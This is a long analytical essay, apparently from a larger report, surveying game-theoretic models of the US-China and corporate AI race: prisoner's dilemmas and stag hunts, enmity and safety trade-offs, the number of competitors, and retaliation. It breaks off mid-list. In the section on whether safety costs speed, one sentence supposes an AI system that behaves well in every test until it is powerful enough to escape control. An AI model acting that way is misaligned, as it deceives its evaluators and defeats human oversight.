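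Another way out of the race is possible if each side can respond to what the other does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety level and waits, while a firm that is behind races to catch up. A firm that pauses can rely partly on its rival's fear of disaster, which gives the rival a reason to stop if it is alone in front. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. But states are harder to observe than firms that sell their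 models to the public, so a government might take longer to learn whether its rival had stopped.

### Slowing down and stopping altogether

In the RAND model, someone develops artificial general intelligence even if both countries restrain themselves, so an agreement changes how dangerous the contest is, but one country still comes second. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, instead starts from an agreement under which neither side builds superintelligence and the status quo continues.

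If one side breaks that agreement, it is certain to win, but it may lose control of what it has built, which would be a disaster for both. Building alone is worthwhile only if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of keeping control, is greater than the loss from disaster, multiplied by the chance of losing control. If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the two are equal when the chance of losing control is 10 per cent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. The post notes that the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, since a rival that has stopped cannot win.

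In the RAND model, fear of losing changes the game. If coming second meant domination by the rival, *B* might be −20 instead of 2. The gain from racing would then rise from 1.6 to 6, and a *c* of 3 would no longer prevent a prisoner's dilemma. Even when both countries are cautious, each has a 50% chance of coming second, so a country that fears second place has a reason to hurry. Making second place more comfortable weakens that reason. Fear of a rival's victory therefore makes an agreement to slow down harder to sustain, but it doesn't increase the temptation to break an agreement to stop that the other side is certain to keep.

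But governments are never certain, and the more a state fears losing, the more it must trust its rival before it agrees to stop. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, and disaster is again nine times as bad as victory is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should stop when it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to stop. If losing is five times as bad, the figure rises to 71 per cent.

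### A model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked whether self-interest could lead two states to pause work on superintelligence. Four variables describe the contest:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1;
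- technological uncertainty, which makes the stronger state less sure of winning.

A state that races moves faster but accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses takes no such risk. Only the winner's level of safety matters, so a state that pauses protects everyone whenever it beats a racing rival. Pausing can therefore become the dominant strategy in this model, which never happens in the RAND model under its usual assumptions.

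Roussel and colleagues find four "worlds". In *Preemption*, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both states race. In *Trust*, which is a stag hunt, the states may both race or both pause. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Their formulas give exact boundaries between the worlds. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on their scale). A state that races against a pausing rival then raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Both states race if the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Both pause if it is more than 8.9 times that value, and between these thresholds the outcome depends on trust.

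At a cost of 2, equal states would be in a stag hunt. If one state has a modest lead (0.2 on the same scale), it pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard races whatever the leader does, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. It would join a pause only if the cost were about 3.6 or more.

Roussel and colleagues emphasise that states are most tempted to sprint when they are neck and neck. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues instead that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. The formulas partly support both views. When rivals are close, the range of costs over which each will race if the other does is largest, but a joint pause also requires the least fear of disaster. A lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause but the laggard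 less willing, and a joint pause needs both states.

The 15 per cent figure is the weakest part of the model. Roussel and colleagues chose it after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which median forecasts of human extinction were often about 5 per cent and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of very bad outcomes. These surveys cover advanced AI in general and do not measure how much danger racing adds compared with pausing, which is the quantity the model requires. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk and gave the same gain in speed, a joint pause between equal states would need a cost of about 6.8 instead of 1.6.

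The model's pause is also more attractive than any pause governments could count on. In the model, if both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence, and by then the risk has fallen to zero. A real moratorium might last for decades without solving the safety problem, or end with some of the danger remaining.

Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The authors also thank members of the institute for comments, but a Belgian public research fund paid for the work. Any reader can check the algebra, but these ties are a reason to look closely at the inputs and at the further claim that governments increasingly fear losing control. The evidence for that claim is open letters, opinion polls and official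 steps such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the first international AI safety summit and the new safety institutes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so governments have moved in both directions.

### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude, without estimating a probability, that the states are playing a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would be as decisive as supporters of racing assume, a race would be so dangerous that both governments would prefer that nobody built it. A state that believed its rival would hold back would therefore hold back too.

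In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their printed table swaps these last two figures, which doesn't fit the game they describe. With the payoffs given here, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

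Another example in the same paper implies a much stricter requirement. In it, the United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. So it builds, accepting a 10 per cent danger to avoid a 20 per cent one. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would too. Katzke and Futerman can answer that the example leaves out war and the damage to democracy at home. If those brought the total danger of building to 50 per cent, then 50 per cent confidence would be enough. The strength of their conclusion therefore depends on how likely these dangers are, even though they take no position on the likelihood of losing control.

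An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses similar assumptions to argue that both countries must race. It describes a "suicide region" in which both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's victory more. It concludes that ignoring the risk is rational because everyone shares the danger and only the winner gets the prize. But the winner is still exposed to that danger. In the forum post's model, with a 50% chance of ruin, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma only if the gain from victory is at least as large as the loss from ruin. The article's argument works better for a state that already expects its rival to race.

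Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This is true in one sense in a stag hunt, where each state prefers joint restraint to every other outcome. But each state controls only its own choice, and if it thinks its rival will probably race, it is rational to race too. Restraint is rational without any trust only in a harmony game, which requires a second racer to add a great deal of danger.

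The game may also differ from one agreement to another. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), say that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. In their account, the reward for cooperating includes avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. A stag hunt describes an agreement to share warnings of accidents well, because a government gains little by cheating on it. A limit on training the most powerful models may have different payoffs, because a government that secretly broke it might gain a large lead.

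### When states care about relative position

In the models so far, a state cares about its rival's success only insofar as that success affects its own payoff. Scholars of international relations use the term *relative gains* when a state also cares how well it does compared with others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures rivalry. A state that pauses to improve safety falls behind a rival that does not, so both cut safety to the minimum. Catalini and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma.

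Their formula alone does not produce a prisoner's dilemma. If racing adds 1 to a state's capability, each state gets 1 − ψ when both race and 0 when both hold back. When ψ is below 1, both states prefer that both race, and the game is a deadlock. It is a dilemma only if ψ is above 1, meaning each state minds its rival's gains more than it values its own, or if the states also care about the danger, which the formula leaves out.

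Adding the rivalry term to the RAND model can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If each state in the stag hunt with *c* = 3 subtracts half its rival's payoff from its own (ψ = 0.5), joint restraint is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to each state, while racing alone is worth 4.6 − 0.7 = 3.9. Racing is now dominant, although neither the technology nor its danger has changed. In general, a state does better by racing against a cautious rival when *g*(1 + ψ) is greater than *c*(1 − ψ), which with these numbers means any ψ above about 0.3.

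As ψ approaches 1, the shared cost drops out of the comparison, because a disaster that hurts both states equally leaves their relative position unchanged. A government might plausibly think this way about some harms, such as an AI-driven financial crisis that it expected to hurt its rival as much. Thinking this way about extinction would mean not caring whether its own country survived as long as the rival perished too. Concern for relative position is therefore a better reason to expect racing when the shared danger is moderate than when it is total.

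Analysts can also count the harms of rivalry twice. *A* − *B* already includes whatever a state expects to suffer under a dominant rival, such as coercion or lost markets, so the rivalry term should cover only the state's dislike of the rival's success for its own sake.

### Beliefs that the model cannot supply

The expected cost *c* is the added chance of disaster from racing, multiplied by the loss. Suppose each country would lose 100 in a disaster, where being first instead of second is worth 8. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt at an added risk of 1.6 per cent. If one government puts the added risk at 1 per cent and another puts it at 3 per cent, they are in different games, even if they agree about everything else. If the loss is 20, the threshold is 8 per cent. The model takes this risk as given, but nobody can measure it to within a few percentage points for a system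 that does not yet exist.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks. If one government believes *c* is 1 and the other believes it is 3, the confident government races whatever its rival does. If the worried government knows this, it expects 3 from racing and 1.4 from holding back, so it races too. Both governments also race if they both believe *c* is 3 but each is convinced that the other believes it is 1.

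Officials' public statements reveal only part of what they believe. President Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests a large *A* − *B* but does not show how much danger he sees. His adviser David Sacks said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Distrust would justify racing in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma racing is the better choice even with perfect trust, so the remark does not show which game he has in mind. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, spoke of a growing need for cooperation but did not say what China would give up for it.

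Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the two presidents needed only to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Such a statement would help if each government believed the other meant it. But a government that privately puts *c* at 1 also has a reason to sound worried, because racing gets it 6.6 if its rival holds back and only 5 if its rival races too.

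## How much safety a racing state gives up

In the games above, each state could only race or hold back, but real governments and companies decide how many months to test a system before using it and how much computing power to spend on checking it instead of improving it. Several models therefore treat safety as a quantity that a state can trade for a better chance of winning.

Most of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released as a technical report in 2013 and that appeared in a journal in 2016.

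### A lead divided by enmity

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

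A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, how much worse the team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Politicians who describe a Chinese victory as enslavement imply an enmity close to 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level slightly below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it accepts defeat instead, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays when

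*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This is the safest it can be without tempting the laggard to overtake, and it has no reason to be less safe because it wins anyway.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance is 60 per cent. It doesn't choose 0.6 because the laggard would then expect a payoff of almost 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from accepting defeat. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

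Lead and safety are on the same scale, so if complete safety takes two years longer than no precautions, a lead of 0.2 is about five months. At an enmity of 1, the leader can spend exactly those five months on safety. This is Amodei's rule that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. At an enmity of 0.5, the rule is too strict. The leader can spend nearly ten months on safety, because the laggard does not want to win badly enough to take the risks needed to overtake.

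Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety. With *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
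|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all capabilities | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of five teams expects to win only one time in five. Its precautions matter only if it wins, so it expects less benefit from being careful.

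As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams can then be careful, and only weak ones take risks. If *μ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five, because the best of five teams is seldom weak.

### What states know about each other

In the table, the danger increases as the teams know more. Unlike a team that knows nothing about its position, a team that knows it is in a close race can tell whether cutting corners would change the result.

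That finding depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)).

The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when it is 10, and over 99 per cent when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' model.

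Luck makes a close race much safer. If two equally capable states both choose safety *s*, a state that cuts its safety by a small amount *h* raises its chance of winning by *mh*/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. But it already wins half the time, and the cut makes each win less likely to succeed by *h*, which lowers its expected payoff by *h*/2. The two effects balance when *s* = 2/(*me*). At an enmity of 1, both states are completely safe if *m* is 2 or less, choose 0.4 if it is 5, and choose 0.2 if it is 10. Without luck, two equal states would take no precautions.

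Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say what extra effort would achieve. Physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American project was becoming large, fast and secret. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have changed the project in much the same way.

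When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, in which case the laggard sees little point in cutting corners and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they find that they are close, both cut safety sharply. In one set of results, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. The main danger when capabilities are private is a weak winner, which requires both states to be weak. When they are public, it is a near tie, which is more common but does less harm when a small lead seldom decides the race.

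The United States and China fall between the two cases. Each can test the models the other's companies release, but not the unreleased ones. If the countries are only months apart and progress is predictable, fuller disclosure could lead both to cut safety. If much still depends on luck, disclosure is more likely to help.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles without showing how many it had, and the United States built its own quickly because it believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows that a state may hurry when it thinks it is behind, but it is weaker evidence about safety because it concerns the number of missiles built, not the precautions either side dropped.

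Two extensions of the model make the race more dangerous. In the first, the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, for example because both states test risky systems during the race, so each state's own care protects it less. When enmity is 1 and capabilities are unknown, states that were already cutting safety then choose half as much safety as before. In the second, a state takes fewer precautions because its rival minds a disaster less. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this when a democracy races an autocracy, because they assume democracies care more about avoiding disasters.

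Knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has stopped. But *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that a delay in learning that a rival has stopped can also keep both sides racing.

### The laggard that gambles

In the two models above, each player chooses its level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states wait and learn. A state can use a new technology before it understands the risks, or wait until it knows how to reduce them. Waiting may let a state that is behind catch up.

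Suppose a laggard will almost certainly lose if it waits. If it gambles by using its best system now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that does each state 100 units of harm, and a 60 per cent chance of losing. If losing does it 50 units of harm, it gambles, because the expected harm is 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 40 from gambling and about 50 from waiting. If losing does it only 20 units of harm, it waits, because the expected harm is 22 from gambling and about 20 from waiting. A weaker laggard, with a 5 per cent chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, would gamble only if losing did it more than about 67 units of harm.

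If the laggard catches up, it understands the technology better and can get the same performance with, say, a 1 per cent chance of disaster. This makes the state that was gambling on a 10 per cent risk safer, but it may make the state that was waiting more dangerous, because that state now has a system worth using. Stafford and colleagues reach the same result in general form. When the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. When hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

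This conflicts with the rule that a smaller lead means less safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two equal teams can each win by being slightly less careful than the other, and neither can improve its position by waiting. When waiting brings knowledge, an equal rival has a fair chance of winning safely later, and a laggard may not. The most dangerous rival is then one that is behind but still close enough to win by taking risks. (Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also took more risks when they were behind.)

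Export controls may therefore reduce the risk if they leave China so far behind that gambling on safety would be pointless. But they may make China more likely to gamble if they increase its hostility and leave it behind but still capable.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total danger through *risk compensation*, the tendency to take more risks when each risk becomes smaller. For example, a state might have to choose between a modest system with a 2 per cent chance of disaster and a powerful one with a 20 per cent chance. The state would lose 100 in a disaster, and the powerful system is worth 15 more to it than the modest one. The extra risk adds an expected loss of 18, so the state uses the modest system. Researchers then reduce the powerful system's risk to 12 per cent. The extra expected loss is now only 10, so the state switches, and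 the chance of disaster rises from 2 per cent to 12. The research makes the world safer only if it brings the powerful system's risk below 2 per cent. If the risk stays high enough that the state still refuses to use that system, the danger doesn't change.

More enmity removes this perverse effect. If the powerful system were worth 25 more because the state feared its rival, the state would already be using it, and the same research would cut the danger from 20 per cent to 12. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when states are holding back from using their riskiest systems. For example, armed forces that keep a person in charge of every strike because they do not trust autonomous weapons might remove that person after a modest gain in reliability.

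### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies instead of states. Each company divides limited resources, such as computing power and skilled staff, between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, they put a larger share of it into speed. Artificial general intelligence then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

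They find that a company expects to gain from building the technology only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies race even though they expect building it to do them more harm than good. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

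Suppose four equal companies race for a prize of 10, with a 15 per cent chance of a disaster in which each would lose 100. The winner's expected payoff is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A company that stays in the race has a one in four chance of winning, so its expected payoff is about 2.1 − 15 = −12.9. If it leaves and the others carry on, its expected payoff is −15. Leaving is better only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about two percentage points.

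Giving every company more resources always brings the technology sooner. It also makes a disaster less likely if the number of companies is below the same critical number, because developers can put more into safety as well as speed, but more likely if the number is above it. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety when there are few companies, although it would still delay the technology.

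The reasoning about racing at a loss applies to states at least as well as to companies. A company can close and its owners can invest elsewhere, but a country that leaves the race is still affected by the result. A government may also stay in because it dreads a rival's victory.

The findings on the number of competitors and their resources are harder to apply to states. A government can merge its own companies, but merging the American and Chinese efforts would require both countries' consent. The race between them would continue even if each had a single developer. Governments can also add money and electricity, so a state that wants more safety need not divert all the resources for it from speed. The finding on resources concerns a change for every competitor, so it does not settle whether export controls, which reduce one side's resources, make the race safer.

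### Whether more competitors make it worse

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that more companies make the race more dangerous. If each additional company brings its own danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. In his main example, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months.

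Polborn, who also worked on the model of speed and safety, reaches the opposite conclusion in an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger, but the player with the loosest limits sets the chance of disaster for everyone. A single developer would be fairly careful, while recklessness is greatest with two players and falls as more join. Among ten players, loosening limits slightly more than the rest barely changes a player's chance of winning but still exposes it to all the added danger.

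This result holds only if players value victory less than they fear disaster. By Polborn's formula, if the benefit of victory is a tenth of the harm from a disaster, the incentive to loosen limits is over 60 per cent weaker with ten players than with two. If the benefit equals the harm, three players are as reckless as two, and if the benefit is greater, three are more reckless than two.

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness matters. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a careless team does harm only if it wins, and any one team is less likely to win as more teams join the race. In Polborn's model, the most careless player endangers everyone whether or not it wins. Which assumption is right depends on the kind of disaster, as does the danger that a second racer adds. Under Polborn's assumption, a state gains no safety by being more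 careful than its rival, so extreme recklessness on all sides is always one possible equilibrium.

Competition can even make developers too slow to release a system. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) models two companies that can release an AI system now or test it privately first. A large first-mover advantage can lead both to release too early. But when private tests are unreliable, each may wait for the other to release its system and reveal the faults. A state could likewise wait for a rival to use a new weapon first. Waiting works only for faults that a developer can correct after the first accident, and the model assumes that companies can withdraw an unsafe system.

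The models agree about enmity and about the rewards for cutting safety, but not about much else:

| What increases | Effect on the danger | Conflicting result |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity | Rises or stays the same (Armstrong and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues) | None |
| The advantage gained by cutting safety | Usually rises (Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, Polborn) | None |
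| Closeness of the race | Rises when capabilities are public (Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Can fall if enmity is high and the laggard is capable (Stafford and colleagues) |
| Number of competitors | Usually rises (Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan) | Can fall beyond two (Polborn) |
| Knowledge of rivals' capabilities, from private to public | Rises or stays the same at an enmity of 1 (Armstrong and colleagues) | Falls unless the race is highly decisive (Emery-Xu and colleagues) |

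### Whether safety costs speed

All these models assume that a developer gains something, usually speed, by being less careful. Rendall and colleagues, for example, assume that artificial general intelligence is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race between the United States and China, uses the common term *alignment tax* for the time and computing power that precautions take. It cites AI companies that shut down their safety teams as evidence that developers try to avoid the tax. The closures suggest that the companies thought they could do without the work, but they do not show how much speed the companies gained.

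Spending on safety often pays for itself. A business will not let an AI agent handle its accounts if the agent sometimes deletes them. Training with human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, turned language models into assistants that people would pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, and predicts that fierce competition will produce a good deal of safety against many kinds of accident.

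Armies need reliable equipment too. American submarines entered the Pacific war in 1941 with a torpedo that the navy had hardly tested with live warheads. It ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy needed almost two years to correct the faults. More testing before the war would have made the submarines more dangerous to the enemy. An army has the same reason to test its drones before using them, since faulty ones might attack its own soldiers.

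Other precautions bring no such reward. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the leading AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports that they rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon delays the model's release and does nothing for most customers. Armies face similar choices. Requiring a code to fire a nuclear weapon prevents unauthorised use, but it could also delay a commander who has lost contact with the capital.

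Competition therefore encourages precautions against failures that appear early and mainly hurt whoever caused them. It does much less to encourage precautions against failures that are rare, that harm everyone, or that nobody notices until it is too late. For example, an AI system could behave well in every test, and so look reliable to its buyers, until it became powerful enough to escape control.

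Precautions that don't slow development can change the results a great deal. If the first half of the safety scale in the model of Armstrong and colleagues did not slow teams down, two equal teams at an enmity of 1 would both choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0, because neither could get ahead by going lower. With a lead of 0.2, the leader could choose 0.7, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 per cent to 30. But if these precautions only correct everyday faults and do not prevent disasters, the chance stays at 80 per cent.

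Taking more care may also delay a state less than it seems. In Gan's example, a company that halves the share of computing power it spends on making AI more capable, from 50 to 25 per cent, reaches the same point after about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the company's total computing power keeps growing. A state with a five-month lead could accept that delay and still be ahead.

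In Gan's model, slowing down reduces the risk far more than devoting more computing power to safety. He starts from an illustrative 75 per cent chance of catastrophe when three companies race. Making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the chance to about 54 per cent, while the common rule on speed lowers it to about 4 per cent. This is because safety knowledge accumulates month by month, and five times as much computing power makes it grow only about 1.6 times as fast. Slowing down helps only if researchers use the extra time to learn, and if safety knowledge did not grow, a slower race would increase the danger because people would be exposed to unsafe systems for longer.

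## When restraint can last

A slower race gives safety researchers more time only if both states keep it slow. In the RAND model's prisoner's dilemma, neither state would keep a promise to hold back, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. But the states in that model choose only once, while real governments can change course every year and respond to what the other did the year before.

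### The threat of retaliation

Suppose two states play the RAND game with *c* = 1 many times, and after each round there is a chance *δ* that they will play again. Both follow a *grim trigger* rule, under which each holds back until the other races, then races for ever. A state that races first gets 6.6 instead of 6 in that round, a gain of 0.6, but only 5 in every later round, a loss of 1. On average there will be *δ*/(1 − *δ*) later rounds. Holding back is better when that number is above 0.6, which requires *δ* to be above 37.5 per cent.

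The threat of retaliation fails if both states know which round will be the last. Neither can retaliate after that round, so both race in it. In the round before, both know that they will race next time, so holding back gains them nothing and they race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they race from the start. When the end is uncertain and the states care enough about the future, restraint can be an equilibrium, a result known as the *folk theorem*. But racing in every round is also an equilibrium, and a state can retaliate only if it can detect that the other has raced.

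An AI race has a further weakness. If one state wins a decisive advantage, its rival may have no way left to retaliate.

### A race that ends when someone arrives

Abraham and colleagues therefore end their repeated game when artificial general intelligence arrives. In each round there is a chance *p* that nobody develops it, in which case the countries collect interim returns from the AI they already have and play again. Each country earns an interim return of *C* if both hold back, while a country that races alone earns *F*. If the technology does arrive, the payoffs of the one-shot model apply.

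In the simplest version, each country commits itself to one pace until the technology arrives. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium when

*C* − *F* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*g* − *c*),

where *g* is again the gain from a better chance of being first. In the example above, *g* − *c* is 0.6. If *p* is 0.5, *C* must exceed *F* by 0.6. If *p* is 0.9, it must exceed *F* by only about 0.07, because the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns instead of one. If *p* is 0.1, the difference must be 5.4.

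*C* is unlikely to exceed *F* even slightly, because a country that races alone will usually have better products to sell and better weapons. Restraint could bring the higher return if racing caused damaging accidents, or if other countries responded to it with trade sanctions. The RAND report does not estimate *F* or *C*.

Retaliation makes the requirement easier to meet. Suppose both countries use the grim trigger and interim returns are the same whatever they do. A country that breaks the agreement then improves its odds of being first for only one round, because its rival races from the next round on. Restraint lasts when the chance of arrival within one round is below *c*/*g*, which is 62.5 per cent in the example.

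A round here is the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and to respond. If the technology has a 30 per cent chance of arriving each year, restraint can last when a round lasts one year but fails when it lasts three, because the technology then has a 66 per cent chance of arriving before the country can respond.

This model assumes that racing affects which country arrives first but not the date of arrival. In practice, racing would probably also bring the date forward, and whether the threat of retaliation can deter a country from racing depends on the chance of arrival while it races. If the chance of arrival were 50 per cent per round under joint restraint but 70 per cent with one country racing, the threat would no longer be enough to sustain restraint.

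Abraham and colleagues also keep *p* fixed, although they note that growing knowledge might make arrival more likely with each round. A rising *p* could seriously weaken restraint. If both countries can foresee a date after which retaliation would come too late, they are like players who know which round is the last, and restraint can unravel long before that date. Uncertainty about when the technology will arrive makes this less likely.

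### Short races and long ones

In an earlier model, too, whether outside rules would help depended on how long the race was expected to last. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 players who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better. Each step of the race brings a small benefit, and the winner gets a large prize. Safe players give up some of their payoff and move at normal speed. Unsafe players move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings. A third type starts out safe and then copies its opponent's last move.

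In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. If unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, there are three ranges of risk:

- Below 33 per cent, the players do better on average if all of them are unsafe.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would do better if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads.
- Above 78 per cent, safe behaviour spreads without any regulation.

Rules that enforce safety therefore help only in the middle range. Adding players who retaliate doesn't change these boundaries, because an unsafe player can win the prize before retaliation does it much harm. In a long race, the benefits of each step matter more than the distant prize, and safe and retaliating players take over. Players can then be more careful than is good for the group, in which case stricter rules would make things worse.

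The percentages have little bearing on states. A 33 per cent risk is tolerable in this model only because players in a disaster lose no more than what they have won. The model also assumes a population that learns by copying, which does not describe two governments. But in the RAND model, retaliation is also weak in a short race.

### Learning that a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin*, the first of two 2026 papers by Fudenberg and Koh, deals directly with the time a rival needs to notice restraint. In its model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each stops permanently. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing. Fudenberg and Koh say this model, like their other one, may also apply to states.

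If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. For a firm whose rival has stopped, another year of progress raises all its future profits by some percentage but also puts them all at risk. Once the yearly risk is greater than the yearly gain, that firm will stop too. Both firms can work this out, so at that point either can stop and rely on the other to follow, and the technology advances no further in any equilibrium. Two competing firms may still go further than a single firm would. In one example, a monopolist stops at a technology level of 0.51, while two competitors may go as far as 0.59.

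The limit disappears if news of a stop travels slowly enough. Their formulas can be applied to two states with these illustrative figures:

- A state's own progress raises its returns by 6 per cent a year.
- Its rival's progress lowers them by 2 per cent a year, so each gains 4 per cent a year when both advance.
- There is an 8 per cent yearly risk of disaster while either is advancing.
- Both discount future returns by 5 per cent a year.

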